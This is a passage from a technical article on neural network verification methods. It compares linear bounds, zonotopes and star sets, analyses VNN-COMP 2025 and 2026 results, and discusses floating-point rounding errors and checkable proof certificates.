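Inequalities for small groups are more practical, and back-substitution can use them as cutting planes with multipliers. For any γ ≥ 0,

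y1 + y2 ≤ y1 + y2 + γ(1 + (z1 + z2)/2 − y1 − y2),

because the expression in brackets is never negative. If γ is at most 1, replacing the remaining y1 and y2 by their upper lines gives the bound x1 + 2 − γ. With γ = 0 its maximum is 3, the old bound, and with γ = 1 it is 2. Larger values make the bound worse again. An inequality that holds for the whole input set also holds in every case, so the verifier can compute the hulls once, before the first split, and reuse them throughout the search.

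A 2022 paper by Claudio Ferrari and colleagues presents MN-BaB, a verifier that uses branch and bound guided by multi-neuron relaxations. Ma and colleagues list it as both complete and multi-neuron. Mao and colleagues cite the paper but write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, to which MN-BaB is an exception.

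## How verifiers choose, and what the comparisons show

The number of inputs rules out some descriptions. Vertex lists work for lines and planes through the input space and for the five-input ACAS Xu networks, but not for a box over 20 or more inputs. Verifiers for image networks therefore use zonotopes, star sets or linear bounds.

The next factor is the number of unstable neurons. Each one can double the number of pieces in an exact analysis, and it lengthens the description of a zonotope or an approximate star set. More unstable neurons hardly change the running time of back-substitution, but they loosen its bounds.

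The choice also depends on what the user wants to know. Back-substitution bounds one linear function at a time, so proving that an image keeps its label among 200 classes takes 199 bounds. A zonotope passes through the network once, and each bound is then a short sum. Repairing a network or mapping its decisions requires the exact pieces. Inequalities and exact star sets are well suited to working backwards from unsafe outputs to the inputs that cause them.

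If a network controls a machine, its output affects its next input, so the verifier has to carry a set of possible states from one time step to the next. Bounds in fixed directions can do this, but they lose part of the relationship between the variables at each step. Zonotopes and star sets keep that relationship in their coefficients, but they grow at each step. A controller with 100 unstable neurons adds 100 vectors to a zonotope per step, or 5,000 after 50 steps, so long analyses need order reduction.

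### Hardware

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and back-substitution consists almost entirely of such arithmetic. Suppose branch and bound has 1,000 open cases, and each needs bounds on 50 functions of a layer with 50 inputs and 50 neurons. The coefficients form 1,000 matrices of size 50 × 50, and a single call multiplies all of them by the layer's weights, using 125 million multiplications. The choice between a neuron's upper and lower line depends only on the sign of one coefficient, so it barely slows the computation. A zonotope's vectors also form a matrix, which the affine layer multiplies by its weights in the same way.

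Linear programs are poorly suited to GPUs. The simplex method moves from vertex to vertex, and each move depends on the one before. Two cases that differ in a single constraint may need different moves, and a different number of them, so thousands of small programs do not run in lockstep. Complete clipping avoids this by adjusting one multiplier at a time, using the same formula in every case.

Adjacency tests look more promising, since each pair of vertices can be tested independently. But polytopes differ in their numbers of vertices and facets, many tests stop early, and the next cut can't begin until the new vertex list is complete. Sotoudeh and Thakur still hoped that GPUs might offset the overhead of tracking faces in more than two dimensions.

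Current tools follow this pattern. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' descriptions of 13 tools. CORA sends zonotopes through the network in batches on a GPU, while NNV computes all its star sets on CPUs. NNV uses the GPU only for a separate statistical method, which gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs.

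### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Teams can choose 64 processor cores without a GPU, or fewer cores with a GPU. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points.

The table gives the results of the 2026 regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. It leaves out ACT, SobolBox and Agate, which came tenth, twelfth and last.

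| Tool | Main description | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | abstraction combined with clause learning | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
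| Bright | linear bounds | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes, boxes | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds, no splits | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |

NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of neuron signs is impossible, it records the conflict so that it can skip the same combination later. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers, who also maintain nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

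The order was similar a year earlier. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 1,566.9 points out of 1,600 for α,β-CROWN, 1,430.2 for NeuralSAT, 1,228.4 for PyRAT, 987.2 for CORA, 796.4 for NNV and 740.3 for nnenum. According to both reports, the best tools combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and a GPU.

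The margins vary widely between benchmarks. The next table shows how many properties each of five tools proved in 2026. A dash means the tool does not appear in the results for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 137 | 130 | 139 |
| Stable controllers (lsnc) | 6 | 68 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 418 | 387 | 258 | 254 | 262 |
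| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 1–308 | 194 | 163 | – | 31 | 22 |
| Aircraft maintenance (Collins) | 400–800 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 127 | 88 | – | 93 | – |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 139 | 75 | – | 80 | – |

Results on ACAS Xu now differ little between the descriptions. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes per case, and nnenum settled 183. Problems with few inputs can still be hard. On the stable controllers, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties, and they proved all 68 that hold. Complete clipping also reduced the number of cases most on this benchmark.

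Zonotopes did comparatively well on some newer properties. The 2026 competition introduced a format for properties that involve several networks or relate inputs to one another, and PyRAT's developers say their relational zonotopes make such properties manageable. On a benchmark derived from ACAS Xu that requires the new format, PyRAT settled 40 of 50 instances, compared with 50 for α,β-CROWN, 38 for Vibecheck and 32 for CORA.

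### Switching descriptions during a run

Many tools use more than one description, and they usually switch when a proof fails. NNV first simulates the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a relaxed star set. If that is too loose, it tries a tighter approximation that uses zonotopes to avoid unnecessary linear programs, and then exact star sets where they are feasible. Its developers choose the starting point for each benchmark based on the size of the network and its inputs, so the exact method may come first on an easy benchmark. nnenum also moves from coarse sets to exact ones.

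The other common reason to switch is the size of the problem. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can compute tight neuron ranges by back-substitution and then use a mixed-integer solver. Bright can pass individual branch-and-bound cases to such a solver. PyRAT keeps using zonotopes but splits the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks.

No tool in the 2026 competition is described as converting between vertices and inequalities during these switches. A tool can start again from the network with a more precise method and reuse the neurons' ranges. These are easy to pass on because each range is only two numbers, and every description can use them. PRIMA and related joint relaxations do convert polytopes between vertices and inequalities, but only for a few neurons at a time.

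### From rankings to descriptions

The rankings do not prove that linear bounds are the best description, as SuperSimple shows most clearly. It computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the same library that α,β-CROWN uses, yet it scored 665 points against 2,344. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN with fixed and then with optimised slopes, and stops if neither proves the property. It has no branch and bound, and it ran without a GPU. It settled 149 of 150 instances on a malware classifier, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, but proved no properties on the CIFAR-100 images.

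Part of that last result comes from how the benchmark was made. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. Another 2026 benchmark had the opposite bias, since 18 of its 60 instances were included because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN still came first, with 27 proofs to Vibecheck's 22 and PyRAT's 6. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, but this does not explain the tool's lead, because it had the top score on all 17 others and lost points only on benchmarks its own team had proposed.

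The same caution applies to star sets. The group that develops NNV also wrote its Python successor, n2v. NNV proved 130 properties on ACAS Xu and 93 on CIFAR-100, while n2v proved 80 on ACAS Xu and none on CIFAR-100.

Some tools also rank low because they entered few benchmarks. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and competed on 11 benchmarks. On those 11, Bright scored 1,000.5 points and PyRAT scored 995.4, but PyRAT finished four places higher overall. CORA finished 758 points behind PyRAT, and about 606 points of that gap came from the 11 benchmarks where CORA scored nothing.

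Counterexamples further complicate the comparison, because an attack can find them without any set description. On each of the two image benchmarks in the table, NNV proved five more properties with star sets than PyRAT did with zonotopes. PyRAT still scored higher on both because it found 66 counterexamples and NNV found only 22. Penalties also lowered NeuralSAT's score, because it gave 94 answers that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Without the penalties, its correct answers would have earned about 140 more points, enough to overtake PyRAT.

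A high score does not establish that a tool's proofs are sound. SobolBox received full marks on two benchmarks in 2026, but it only samples the network and reports that a property holds if the estimated output range looks safe. Its developer calls this method unsound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT may have an advantage on this benchmark, but its result needs independent checking because on another benchmark, with eight violated properties, it found one counterexample and received seven penalties.

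Experiments that change only the description are rare, and their results are mixed. Star sets were far faster than polytopes with the same splits and hardware, but using octatopes in nnenum brought no overall gain, and using WraLU's hulls in PRIMA changed the number of verified images only slightly on most networks. In each case, the people who proposed the new description ran the test, mostly on one family of networks.

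A better test would run linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets inside one branch-and-bound program, with the same attack, splitting rule and hardware. Vibecheck contains all three, so it would be a natural place to try this. Without such a test, the competition results are weak evidence about the sets, though they are good evidence about whole tools.

### Rounding errors

Verifiers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur argue that these errors harm inequalities more than vertices. Suppose that an earlier calculation has left an error of 10⁻⁷ in the slope s of the inequality x2 ≤ s · x1. The boundary is then wrong by 10⁻⁷ at x1 = 1 and by 10⁻⁴ at x1 = 1,000, so even a small polytope near x1 = 1,000 is affected by the larger error. Ideally the rounded inequality would be most accurate near the polytope, but Sotoudeh and Thakur know of no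 efficient algorithm that finds the best one. They add that libraries such as APRON give reasonable results in low dimensions, whereas a network layer can have hundreds of dimensions.

An error of 10⁻⁷ in one coordinate of a vertex moves that corner by 10⁻⁷, and no other point of the polytope moves further. (Floating-point errors grow with the size of the number, so distant corners are less accurate too, but the error does not spread along a face.)

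A misplaced corner can still invalidate a proof. The exact outputs of the small network form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If rounding moves the last two to (1.9999999, 0) and (0, 1.9999999), the verifier will "prove" that y1 + y2 never exceeds 1.9999999, when its true maximum is 2.

Inequalities are easier than vertices to protect against rounding error. If the coefficient of xi is wrong by at most δ, and |xi| is at most R on the set, then adding δR to the right-hand side keeps every true point. A vertex would have to move outwards, in a direction that depends on the faces around it. In SyReNN, enlarging the polygons could also make them too thick for the two-dimensional algorithm. SyReNN's developers suggest exact fractions or a second pass in higher precision. For a zonotope, one extra vector along each axis can cover the rounding error in that coordinate, instead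 of the outward-rounded intervals that DeepZ uses.

These precautions can conflict with the choice of hardware. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness on CPUs, but they entered the 2026 competition with a GPU machine, after using 64 cores and no GPU in 2025. PyRAT earned about 76% of the available points in both years, though the benchmarks differed.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they published two rankings, one requiring an exact violation and one allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid and 19 of NNV's answers became incorrect. Its score fell from 796 to 697, and it dropped behind nnenum.

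A tolerance on the inputs is a more serious problem because it enlarges the set of inputs being checked. In the small network, y1 + y2 ≤ 2 holds for every allowed input. If x1 may exceed its limit by 10⁻⁶, the input (1.000001, 0) gives y1 + y2 = 2.000002. A proof for the original inputs and a counterexample from the enlarged set can then both be correct, so the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. If a counterexample's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still receives its points, but the organisers cannot use it to penalise another tool's proof.

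### Proofs that another program can check

A certificate makes it unnecessary to trust the solver's arithmetic. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that each step of a verifier should output its multipliers as exact fractions. If a case of branch and bound contains no inputs, the multipliers are the weights of Farkas's lemma. If the step derives a new bound c · x ≤ τ from a list Ax ≤ b, they are weights y ≥ 0 with

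Aᵀy = c and b · y ≤ τ.

Such weights can justify a tighter range for a neuron, a fixed sign or a new cutting plane. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare fractions, so it can be a short program.

For example, in the small network, the joint inequality y1 + y2 − x1 ≤ 1 and the bound x1 ≤ 1, combined with weights (1, 1), prove that y1 + y2 ≤ 2. A solver might return (0.9999999, 1) instead. The checker has to reject these weights because x1 no longer cancels and the coefficients of y1 and y2 are slightly less than 1.

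The proof is easy to rescue if the variables have known ranges. The rounded weights give

0.9999999(y1 + y2) + 0.0000001x1 ≤ 1.9999999.

The missing part of the sum, 0.0000001(y1 + y2 − x1), is at most 0.0000005, because y1 and y2 are at most 2 and x1 is at least −1. So y1 + y2 ≤ 2.0000004, which is slightly weaker than the exact bound but still proves the limit of 2.5.

Proof size is a greater obstacle than rounding. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero weights. With separate variables for the input and output of every ReLU, an ACAS Xu network has 610 variables, so 611 weights are enough to close one case. But branch and bound needs a certificate for every case it closes, and a hard property can have millions of cases. A verifier that finishes with fewer cases therefore produces a shorter proof, even if the proof takes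 longer to find.

The solver Marabou already produces proofs based on Farkas's lemma. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a certified checker for them in the theorem prover Imandra, so a proof that passes the check can be trusted even if Marabou has bugs. They also expect the checker to make neural network verifiers easier to use inside theorem provers, many of which already call solvers for logical formulas. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its 2025 and 2026 organisers both name them as a longer-term goal.

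Even an exact certificate is usually about the network as a formula over the real numbers, but the deployed program rounds at every step and may add the terms of a sum in a different order. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) consider verifying that program directly in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, using tools that can reason about floating-point arithmetic and other details of the code.
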